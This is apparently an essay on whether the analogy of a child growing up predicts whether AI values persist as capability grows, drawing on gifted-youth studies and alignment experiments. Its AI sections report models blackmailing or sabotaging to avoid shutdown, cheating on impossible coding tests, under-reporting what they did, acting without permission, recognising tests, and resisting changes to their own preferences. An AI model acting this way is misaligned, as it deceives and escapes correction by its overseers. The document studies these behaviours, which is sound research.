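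Since 1971, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 very able Americans, a group that had gained much more than usual. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that the study found most of them by letting pupils who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test at about 12 or 13 sit the SAT, an American university entrance exam for people four or five years older. Their scores were distributed like those of ordinary high-school students, though few of the younger pupils had studied algebra.

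Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996), in *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, tested the values of 203 people from the top 1% at age 13 and again at 33. Their questionnaire weighs six interests against one another: theoretical, economic, political, aesthetic, social and religious. The average correlation between the two tests was 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that someone in the top half at 13 is still there at 33 is:

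P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With a correlation r of 0.37, P is 62%, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Knowing how religious a gifted 13-year-old is compared with others therefore tells us only a little about the adult. Measurement error lowers the figure, as in every study of this kind.

The researchers also compared how each person ranked their interests at 13 and at 33. This tests the persistence version of the argument more directly, because it doesn't depend on how a person compares with others. The median correlation was 0.39 and the mean 0.30. A mean below the median suggests that a minority changed a great deal, perhaps even reversing their priorities. With only six interests to rank, though, one or two swaps can lower a person's correlation considerably. A person's strongest interest at 13 was more likely than chance to be either their strongest at 33 or closely related to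 it.

Career interests were somewhat more stable. Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995) tested 162 gifted people at 13 and again at 28. The median correlation between the two tests was 0.46 when comparing different people's scores on the same interest, and 0.57 when comparing each person's scores across interests.

| Group | Ages | Years between tests | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German general population | 21 to 23 | 2 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
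| German general population | 26 to 35 | 9 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| German general population | 42 to 46 | 4 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
| Gifted Americans, values | 13 to 33 | 20 | 0.37 on average |
| Gifted Americans, career interests | 13 to 28 | 15 | 0.46 (median) |

The gifted group's values look about as stable as anyone's, allowing for the long interval between measurements and the young age at the first one. Because the questionnaires differ, the table can't show whether gifted people change slightly more or slightly less than others, but it does make it unlikely that high ability causes people to lose their values.

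The study is less relevant to larger gains than it first appears, because it measured how well values last in people who are already very able, rather than how well they last while people become so. The top 1% begins about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 2.3 logits, so these children were already ahead of the average adult when they were first asked about their values. Any effect of their unusual gain on those values had mostly happened by 13, and from then on they had about as much growing left as other teenagers.

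How participants were selected also limits the conclusions. Everyone in the study was gifted, so there is no ordinary group to compare them with. People who still answer questionnaires after twenty years may also lead steadier lives than those who lost touch. But the group varies enough in ability for effects of ability to show. Lubinski and Benbow point out that the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to beyond 200, more than a third of the whole range. Within it, the highest scorers at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest scorers. Researchers could therefore check whether the highest scorers' values also changed more, which would be a better test than any result so far.

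*Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023), a later follow-up, surveyed two groups of more gifted people at age 50. One group had been in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 12, and the other had studied for doctorates at leading science and engineering departments. About seven in ten of each group replied. The survey was new and drew on suggestions from nearly 100 social scientists, so it shows what these people cared about at 50 but not whether they had cared about it at 12.

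An earlier round of the same survey, with the top 1% and the top 0.5%, found that men and women differed in their priorities in much the same way as ordinary men and women do. This hints that exceptional people divide their concern among work, family and community as the rest of us do. If very high ability led to strange values, the first signs might appear in a group like this. But even these people are only a few logits above average, and they grew up among everyone else.

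### Outgrowing stuffed animals

Surveys can only cover gains that some people have made. Two arguments about what growing up does to values in general are meant to apply beyond those gains.

A commenter on an online forum suggested that minds become less idiosyncratic as they grow up, just as experts at a game play much more alike than beginners do. The commenter imagined a society of three-year-olds building an AI and debating whether it would be kind to stuffed animals for their own sake. A newborn will very probably come to care about stuffed animals and very probably stop later. In the commenter's view, adults would find the debate silly because people rightly outgrow that concern. Perhaps empathy for kittens is a more advanced version of the same thing, and people would outgrow it too if they grew up enough.

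The argument is weakest on what growing up involves, and the commenter admitted to having no detailed account of it. A three-year-old who stops worrying about a teddy bear has learned that the bear feels nothing. The child still cares about things that can be hurt, but no longer counts the bear among them. Kittens can be hurt, so learning more would not remove concern for them in the same way. The comparison with games has a related problem. Expert players converge because the rules define winning, and players who want the same thing find the same ways to get it, but nothing defines the aim of a life in that way.

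A weaker form of the argument still holds. The three-year-olds could not have known which of their concerns rested on a mistake. Adults may likewise hold some values for reasons that a much smarter mind would recognize as mistaken, and we can't tell in advance which ones.

### Are values malleable by nature?

Another writer on AI alignment defends a more general claim, that human values are malleable. The writer describes three kinds of change, and counts a change as real only if it could have gone another way. A person can replace a value, as when someone decides that animals matter morally and gives up meat. They can add one, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. Or they can refine one, as when someone who thought honesty meant never stating a falsehood decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

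This condition is meant to answer the objection that the adult's values were in the child all along and merely unfolded. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep people safe. If both outcomes are possible from the same starting values, those values didn't determine which adult the child became.

The main argument is that nobody's picture of the world is complete, so people keep running into situations they had never imagined and have to form views about them. Technology constantly produces such situations. Nobody had opinions about the ethics of artificial wombs before someone came up with the idea. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent, which affect people's values in ways they can't fully foresee. Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes people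 who try to acquire a value on purpose, such as someone who works at enjoying classical music before they can hear what is good about it.

A defender of fixed values can reply that only shallow values change, but this could explain any change, because one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. For example, someone who likes chocolate will lose interest in a yellow box of chocolates once it is empty, but they still like chocolate. A new love of poetry may likewise be just a new route to pleasure, but "this person seeks pleasure" doesn't predict whether they will take up poetry or jazz.

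This seems the most solid reason to expect larger gains in capability to bring larger changes in values. A more capable mind has more options and meets more situations it hasn't thought about, so it has more new views to form. A superhuman AI would meet far more such situations than any person, and its developers would have no views about many of them either.

### When change is growth

The analogy can still hold if values are malleable, though, because its second premise allows them to "extend sensibly" to new situations. Most adults don't regret that they no longer think like five-year-olds. A change that the person endorses, such as a more refined idea of honesty, may be development rather than loss. Turner's value-changing pills support the same view. Few people would knowingly swallow one that removed everything they cared about, so perhaps people mostly steer their own changes towards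 results they can accept.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the person endorses the change before or after it happens. Approval afterwards is weak evidence, since even a man who joins a cult will usually say that he has finally seen the truth. Approval beforehand is a stricter test, and ordinary growing up doesn't always pass it. Many 20-year-olds would be dismayed to learn how much they will care about mortgages and school catchment areas at 45, and the fall in openness to change among the Germans is roughly this kind of shift. A fairer test might be whether the younger person would approve if they understood the reasons for the change, but nobody can run it on a five-year-old, who would have to grow up to understand them.

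A person's own approval does much to settle whether a change in them was good, but an AI's approval settles much less, because a system that had drifted from its developers' aims could sincerely endorse its new ones. The developers want to know whether they themselves would endorse those new aims.

### A hundred thousand years with the same brain

Byrnes gave Burget the example of humanity going from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. That is the largest gain people have ever made, and a child's growth into an adult looks small beside it, at least in power.

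In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes uses a story to show how such a gain affects a designer's plans. Ev, a demigod, designs human beings and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. Several kinds of things would surprise her on her return. Some people care intensely about arbitrary matters, such as the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some dislike parts of her design and change them, taking Ozempic to curb their hunger or Adderall to hold their attention. New inventions, such as television, have also given people's old drives new targets.

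Byrnes suggests that, given enough time and technology, whole cultures drift toward things that satisfy inborn drives more directly, as ice cream, video games and social media do compared with what came before them. Individuals don't have to follow, and he has no wish to take cocaine himself. He thinks people's most cherished values have held up better because they come from social drives, which nothing yet satisfies as well as other people do, but he worries that AI companions will. If he is right, love and friendship have lasted partly because they had no convincing substitute, just as the chief executive in the critic's example stayed honest until he could reach the share-price ticker.

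Other writers think Ev should be pleased. Kaj Sotala points out that the drives she installed still work, since people like sweet food, eat when hungry and enjoy sex. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace go further, in Byrnes's summary. Humanity hasn't died out. Birth rates in most countries are well below the 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population steady, but most people still want children and have some. Their descendants may one day settle other planets, which would be a great success for human genes. Population growth also supports their view, since more than eight billion people are alive today, compared with perhaps fewer than a million when Ev left.

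Byrnes replies that nobody can say whether Ev would be happy, because her aims in the story are too vague. If people one day replaced their DNA with a tougher molecule that did the same job, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on preferences she had never considered. His main point is that she would be surprised, and that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more. He admits that Ev could have foreseen some of it and that AI developers may do better. But he expects some developers to reason poorly about the drives they install, and even careful ones to struggle to predict what a system will do with options nobody has yet imagined.

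Both sides judge people by Ev's goal, the spread of their genes, which the people themselves never had. As Pope argued about the condom example, missing that goal doesn't show that anyone lost a value they once held. A better question for the developmental analogy is whether we still care about what people cared about 100,000 years ago. The evidence is thin, but at around that time, people at Qafzeh in what is now Israel buried a child with deer antlers laid across the chest. The grave suggests that they loved their children in a way we still understand.

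If family affection has survived a gain of that size, it is the best human example of the persistence version. But no single mind went through the gain. Each generation started as helpless infants with the same inborn drives and learned its values from people who had only slightly more power than their own parents. The drives persisted through a great increase in power, but the learned values only had to last one lifetime at a time. An AI that made a comparable gain in a single run would have to keep its learned values throughout.

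## What happens to AI systems' values as the systems become more capable?

AI researchers can train two copies of a model on almost the same data, changing one ingredient, and compare how the copies behave in the same awkward situation. Nobody can raise the same child twice, once with lessons about honesty and once without. But researchers still have to infer a model's values from what it does or which of two options it picks, as they do with people.

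Studies often treat three questions as one: whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, whether it survives later training that makes the model more capable, and whether more capable models behave better or worse than weaker ones. The answers can differ. For example, a model might be honest across a wide range of subjects, then lose that honesty while being trained to program.

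### From medical advice to computer code

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct learned in one field carries over to others in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in which a good answer requires honesty, caution or another desirable trait. In one, a blogger asks whether a turmeric study that the model cited earlier exists, and the model earns reward for withdrawing the claim. The team then gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, with identical data for 95% of the training. For the remaining 5%, one model got health conversations of this kind and the other got more of the ordinary data.

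The model trained on health conversations did better than the other model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. One test consists of impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 40% for avoiding cheating and the other model 14%, so cheating was still common.

A model trained on conversations from twelve fields, including law and engineering, improved on 44 of 53 tests and got significantly worse on three. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant gain on any of the ten tests checked. The improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the subjects of the conversations.

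Some of the improvement came from greater caution. The model trained on all twelve fields refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the ordinary model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on requests that both models answered, it still did better in 19 of 20 tests.

It's debatable how widely the good behaviour generalised. Inventing a medical study and faking a program's results are both dishonest, and Jagadeesh and colleagues think a general tendency towards honesty may explain the good behaviour in both cases. If so, the model learned something closer to a value than to a list of rules, as the optimists would hope. However, the average correlation between two alignment tests across OpenAI's models is only about 0.1, so a model that does well on one is only slightly more likely to do well on another.

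In a fictional office scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a scenario tempted it to.

| Extra training data | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
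|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
| The AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in situations nearly identical to the test barely helped. The advice data worked best, although it never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Three million tokens of it did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model behaved better in a broader assessment.

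In Alexander's example, a child punished for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and is more likely to learn the first if a parent explains what is wrong with stealing. Explanations may help a model in the same way, though Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

One finding with no counterpart in childhood is that Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Children don't become more likely to blackmail people when they are called by a different name. But a language model can play many characters, and some of Sonnet 4's good behaviour seems to have belonged only to the character called Claude.

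### Bringing a model up

Two proposals would build values into AI systems early, as parents do with children, but neither has produced a trained model. Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model rewrite the training text. They concede that the existing model might have weak values itself, but think it would be safe enough to use as a teacher if nobody was trying to corrupt it.

Drechsler and Plump want to add explicit rules that a computer can check, and have written a small program to demonstrate them. Each rule has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program compares telling the truth with lying, starting with the highest-priority rule. It selects the lie because the truth would endanger a life, but still records the lie as a breach of truthfulness. If two options break the same rules, the program reports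 that the rules don't settle the choice, and a teacher could use such cases in further lessons.

Somebody has to tell the program that the truth would endanger a life, and to supply harder judgements, such as whether a piece of advice is manipulative. Most of the moral difficulty is in these judgements, which a computer can't check.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch and varied only what the models read about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For two of the models, they added made-up news reports, film plots and research papers amounting to about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or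 to the assistant's own.

| What the model read | Bad choices, on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices, on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and it helped even on topics the documents never mentioned. Some of the benefit lasted after all four models went through the same further training in conversation and safety. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

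Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of this initial training gave most of the benefit, so developers could use the method on a model they already have. This counts against the idea that values must be present from the start of training, at least for values this shallow. The models only had to pick the better of two written options, which is very different from behaving well when a task gives them a reason not to.

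Anthropic's researchers got a similar result on a harder test. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, because the researchers hoped the model would generalise as a healthy person does.

### Early values, then mathematics

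None of these results shows what happens when a model with early values becomes much more capable. The later training in Tice and colleagues' experiment was mostly about conversation, and it included safety examples. Kutasov and colleagues followed several versions of a small Claude model through RL and found that those with the constitution documents stayed ahead of those without them. But they chose RL exercises that teach a model to avoid harm, so the experiment didn't test whether early values survive training that doesn't reinforce them.

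OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test closer to an engineering degree. The researchers started with a model that had finished its initial training on text and was about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well, trained another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and gave a third version neither set. This extra stage is called midtraining because it comes between the initial training and the later training in skills.

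All three versions then received the same intensive training, including RL, in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training. They ended up about equally good at science questions and programming contests, so any difference in behavior should have come from the documents.

| Tests after the reasoning training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues | The version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples worst, but the gaps were small |
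| Conversations, including tests for deception and blackmail | Good and bad examples had similar effects on all but two tests, which pointed in opposite directions |
| Agent tasks, such as programming problems that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference on average between the three versions |

The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. In the conversations, both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the version trained without them. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that training on documents about failures of either kind may help a model learn good conduct faster later.

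The reasoning training mattered more than the documents. As this training went on, behaviour improved on every conversation test except blackmail, even though the training didn't reward good behaviour. On the multiple-choice questions, the versions with good examples and those with no documents stayed level or got slightly worse.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the persistence version of the argument in an AI system. Researchers tried to instil good values in a model, greatly increased its ability without trying to change those values, and then observed its behaviour. The model's final behaviour depended mostly on its most recent training. The early training in values made little difference, so the experiment doesn't support the hope that early values persist. The gain in ability didn't wreck the model's behaviour either, as a sharp left turn would, so the results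 don't fit either side's account very well.

The experiment can't settle the matter, partly because training on documents about well-behaved AIs may teach a model what people expect an AI to do without instilling any values. The model was also trained on only about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues had used. OpenAI suggests using more documents, adding them earlier, or trying a different kind, such as examples of a model reasoning about its own rules.

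Later training can also weaken values directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model for good conduct, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a broad test of misbehaviour outside medicine fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a fall of 0.36 for a comparison model.

This evidence of persistence is weaker than it looks because the comparison model had received no RL. The researchers acknowledge that a long course of RL on anything might have made the behaviour harder to shift. They also warn that the same process could fix undesirable traits in place.

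### Do preferences settle as models grow?

A larger group of studies compares weak models with strong ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then looked for a set of numbers that would predict each model's choices. The chance of preferring x to y is:

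P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is how much the model values an event on average, σ is how much that value varies each time the model is asked, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the fraction into a probability. If the model values x one point more than y on average, and σ is one point for both, the fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the model prefers x about 76% of the time. This resembles the Rasch model, but compares the values of two events instead of ability and difficulty.

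The formula fitted the more capable models better. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers checked. The more capable models also had preferences more like one another's, probably because developers train them on much the same text.

Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, which OpenAI presumably never intended. More capable models generally ranked gaining power by force low, which is reassuring. But they also gave low rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, and the stronger the preference, the lower the ranking. If models acted on these rankings, more capable ones would hold on to their values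 more firmly, including any that their developers wanted to correct. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models resist changes to their values.

Later work has cast doubt on this consistency. A model that would choose a treatment that eases a disease over a new library should also choose a treatment that cures the disease over the same library. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 ladders of such events, each with seven steps from worst to best, and compared every step with 30 other events. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's event as that event improved. The table gives the share of comparisons that three models from one family passed.

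| Model | Without time to reason | With time to reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one in both conditions, and time to reason improved consistency more than size did. The test is strict, because a single small dip means failure, but it is also lenient in passing a model that always picks the library, whatever the treatment does. Still, all three models took the same test, and consistency didn't simply rise with size.

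The two findings may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to fairly strong, and consistency could rise over that range and then level off. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that the way developers make small models out of large ones may improve consistency, in which case the models in the family differ in more than size.

It is also unclear whether such preferences affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings to seven recent models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the preferences didn't work as incentives, whereas a child who says she prefers chocolate to carrots will usually tidy her room faster for chocolate. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes other recent work in which models gave nearly identical answers about their values and then often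 acted differently. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to people's conduct too, but they may reveal very little about how models behave.

### Comparing one release with the next

News reports usually judge how values change with capability by comparing a company's newest model with its last one. OpenAI's recent releases don't show a steady trend. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on the desirable traits they measured rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI later tested whether models overstep their limits when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra much less likely to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised purchases, in simulated browsing and office work.

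In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission. OpenAI dropped it to focus on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

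Critics could cite GPT-6.1 as a model that became less aligned as it became more capable, and optimists could cite GPT-6 as one that became more aligned. Neither example isolates the effect of capability, because between releases a company also changes the training text, the RL exercises, the safety training and often the tests. Similarly, if a couple's second child is more honest than the first, it might be because the second is cleverer, but it might also be because the parents had more practice or because the family had moved house and changed schools.

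Released models are also a biased sample. Companies try to release models that pass their tests, so behavior can seem to improve from one release to the next even if the models in development are getting harder to align. GPT-6.1 is unusual mainly because the public heard about it.

A fairer comparison would train models of several sizes by the same method and give them all the same tests. Following a single model through its training, as OpenAI did in the midtraining study, comes closer to this than comparing products does. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models become more capable.

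### When the model recognises the test

A test of character works best when people don't know they are being tested. A model that recognises a test can pass it without being any more trustworthy, and a more capable model will probably recognise more tests. That makes GPT-6 Astra's perfect score for not overstepping its limits hard to interpret. Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal whether it knew it was being tested. But OpenAI is still investigating what its findings on GPT-6 Astra mean for this kind of monitoring, and says that researchers also need auditing methods beyond it.

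Researchers can reduce the problem by using real conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 tests on privacy-protected records of how people use OpenAI's products. The model trained for good conduct still did better on 14 of the 16, so it wasn't behaving well only because it recognised artificial tests. Its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or some of the larger gain may have come from the model recognising artificial tests, which the researchers don't rule out.

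More realistic tests can't give a model abilities it doesn't have yet. In the critic's example, no test could have given the chief executive a real chance to seize the share-price ticker before he had the power to do so. Testers today can give a model a made-up chance to escape human control and check what it does. They can't check how it would treat options that nobody has thought of, or that only a much more capable system could carry out. Kutasov and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, although Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their blackmail scenarios, they can't rule out some other situation in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

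## How much does the mismatch weaken the analogy?

Nobody can test how today's models would use powers that only a far more capable model would have, so predicting that model's behaviour requires some reasoning by analogy. The analogy with childhood fits badly in size, speed, kind and end point. That alone doesn't refute it, because any two things differ in many ways and most of the differences don't matter.

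The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as reasoning from accepted similarities between two systems to the conclusion that they share a further one. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they circle the Sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and several have moons. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for Earth and one for Mars. The rows show similarities between the planets, and each column shows how a planet's other features affect its ability to support life. Reid pointed to many similarities but knew almost nothing about what makes a planet habitable, so his argument was weak.

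In 1966, Hesse accepted an analogy only if the first system's features were causally linked and nobody had shown that the second system lacked something essential to the first. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. The encyclopedia entry objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Rectangles and boxes differ in many basic ways, but someone who knows that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with the same perimeter can reasonably and correctly guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with the same surface area.

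Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, therefore requires whoever makes the argument to start by stating what links the known features to the further one in the familiar case. In the rectangle example, this link is the proof about squares. A difference then counts against the argument only if it removes something the link depends on.

A similarity can even weaken an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was more likely to have had life then because cold hinders life. In the same way, some differences between AI and children strengthen the optimists' case, such as developers' ability to go back to a saved copy of a model.

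Under Bartha's test, critics also have to say which link in the analogy fails. They are right that AI is different, but that doesn't identify the link. Nor is it enough to answer every comparison by imagining a system powerful enough to escape it, since a critic who does this can never lose the argument.

### What keeps a person's values in place?

In the order version of the analogy, the link is that judging an outcome takes less ability than bringing it about, so a learner can be a good judge before it can do much. The persistence version has no agreed link, because nobody has established why values often last while a child grows. Each possible explanation makes a different mismatch critical.

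| Possible reason why a person's values last | What would remove it in an AI |
|---|---|
| Inborn drives that nobody can edit | Kind: developers may not build such drives in, and the AI may be able to edit itself |
| Habits that nobody retests | Kind: further training keeps trying alternatives |
| Constant correction by other people | Speed: fewer checks for each gain in capability |
| Neighbours of similar power | End point: no neighbour can restrain it |
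| Few chances to get what one wants in another way | Size: a large gain brings many new options |
| Unwillingness to give up what one cares about | None of the four, as far as anyone knows |

The last row gives optimists their best reason for hope, and it is the idea behind Turner's value-changing pills. If a mind keeps its values because it is unwilling to change them, more capability could make those values more secure, since a smarter mind can better foresee what would change them. But the same unwillingness would protect bad values, including any the developers wanted to correct. It also protects only against changes the mind foresees, and people rarely notice their values drifting.

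The difference in size barely weakens the version of the analogy about order, because a later gain can't change which ability came first. It weakens the version about persistence a great deal if people stay loyal to their values partly because they lack alternatives, as the chief executive did before the share-price ticker came within reach. It matters less if inborn drives keep people loyal to their values, since family affection seems to have lasted through a hundred thousand years of growing human power.

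A fast learner can still develop its abilities in the usual order. Speed only shortens the stage at which its judgement is ahead of its power, though if that stage lasts a week, overseers will hardly have time to use it. A drive or habit also doesn't weaken simply because abilities grow quickly. Speed undermines the persistence version of the analogy only to the extent that values last because other people keep correcting them, which is probably partly true of children.

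The difference in kind between a child and an AI weakens both versions of the analogy more than any other mismatch. Judgement and caring develop together in a child, but they needn't in a language model, and because the model's abilities are uneven, it may become powerful in one field before it has good judgement in another. The difference also weakens the comparison on persistence, for both inborn drives and untested habits. How much depends on whether developers build in anything like human drives.

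The end point of the gain is a separate issue from its size. By the rough conversion used earlier, the forecasters' threshold for ASI is about one childhood's gain above the best professional. The size of that last gain is familiar, but a child starts it far below its overseers and an AI would start it above them. If people's values last because neighbours can restrain them, the analogy fails completely, however slowly the AI improves. The order version of the analogy is weaker too, because once an AI is above the human level, people can confirm that its judgement is still good only where they can check its answers.

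### What extrapolation costs

When nobody knows how capability and values are linked, researchers can only extend the pattern and hope that it continues. Statisticians can calculate part of the resulting uncertainty. Suppose researchers could measure capability on a scale where a toddler scores 0 and an average 25-year-old scores 1. The threshold for ASI would then be between 2 and 3, because the best professionals are already well above the average adult. Suppose they also measured how far each person's values had moved, and fitted a straight line to data from 20 people spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

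The line gives a prediction for any capability x. According to Core2Learn's *10.7 Estimation and Prediction*, the uncertainty about a new individual includes an extra 1 that the uncertainty about the average lacks. The variance of the prediction error is:

variance = s² × [1 + 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx]

Here s is the typical scatter of people around the line, n is the number of people, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of their capabilities from the mean. The 1 accounts for the new individual's own scatter. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the data.

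For the 20 people, the mean of x is 0.5 and Sxx is 1.84. At the mean, the bracket is 1 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.05, so the typical error is √1.05 s, or 1.02 s. At x = 3, the last term is 2.5²/1.84 = 3.39, so the bracket is 4.44 and the typical error is 2.11 s, about twice as large.

That sounds modest, but the formula works only if the line stays straight. Suppose the true relationship bends so slightly that the best straight line is never off by more than half of s anywhere between 0 and 1. With only 20 people, researchers would usually miss the bend. The last column below shows how far off the line would be further out.

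| Capability, in childhoods | Typical error if the line is straight | Further error from the unnoticed bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 1.5 s | 6.8 s |
| 3 | 2.1 s | 19.5 s |

At three childhoods, the bend adds about nine times as much error as everything the formula includes. With 200 people instead of 20, the typical error at that distance would fall to about 1.2 s, and researchers would probably notice the bend, but they still couldn't tell from the data whether it continued the same way further out. This is why Penn State's *4.11*, a page from an online statistics course, limits the formula to values within the scope of the model.

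Real data on values are also worse than this example, because the longest study that begins before adulthood covers about a sixth of the gain. If the 20 people all came from the last sixth of childhood, the error at x = 3 would be more than nine times s even with a perfectly straight line, because the slope is hard to estimate from such a short range.

Extending a child's early growth in a straight line overestimates the adult. OpenStax's *14.5 Predictions and Prediction Intervals* warns against using a line fitted to boys' heights from ages three to ten to predict height at 25. Boys of that age grow about 6 centimetres a year, so the line would give a height of nearly 2.3 metres at 25. Similarly, for test scores, a straight line through the average W scores at ages two and ten reaches 593 at 25, but the real average is about 518, an error slightly larger than the whole gain from toddler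 to adult.

Nobody knows which way a line for values would bend. It might flatten, since people's values change more slowly as they get older, and that would support the optimists. It might also drop suddenly when a new option appears, as the ticker example suggests, and earlier data would show no sign of the drop.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Pope replies that a mechanism can work at scales far beyond those found in nature. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for vastly larger machines. Pope argues that until someone understands in detail how human values form, no one can justifiably conclude that the process would fail in a superintelligence.

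Flight shows how much it helps to understand the physics. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed. A bird made k times as long, with the same shape, would weigh k³ times as much but have only k² times the wing area, so it would have to fly √k times as fast. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms and the largest airliners can take off at about 575 tonnes, nearly 29,000 times as much. That makes k about 31 and √k about 5.5. A bird that flew at 15 metres per second would need to fly at about 83 metres per second if scaled up to the airliner's weight, which is roughly how fast such an airliner takes off.

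Extrapolating from the weights of birds would have ruled out airliners, whereas the formula shows what to keep and what to change. Wings still work at an airliner's size, but flapping doesn't because muscles can't supply the power, so the machine needs engines. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and the brothers built wings that twisted in the same way. Later builders kept the principle but replaced the twisting wing with hinged flaps.

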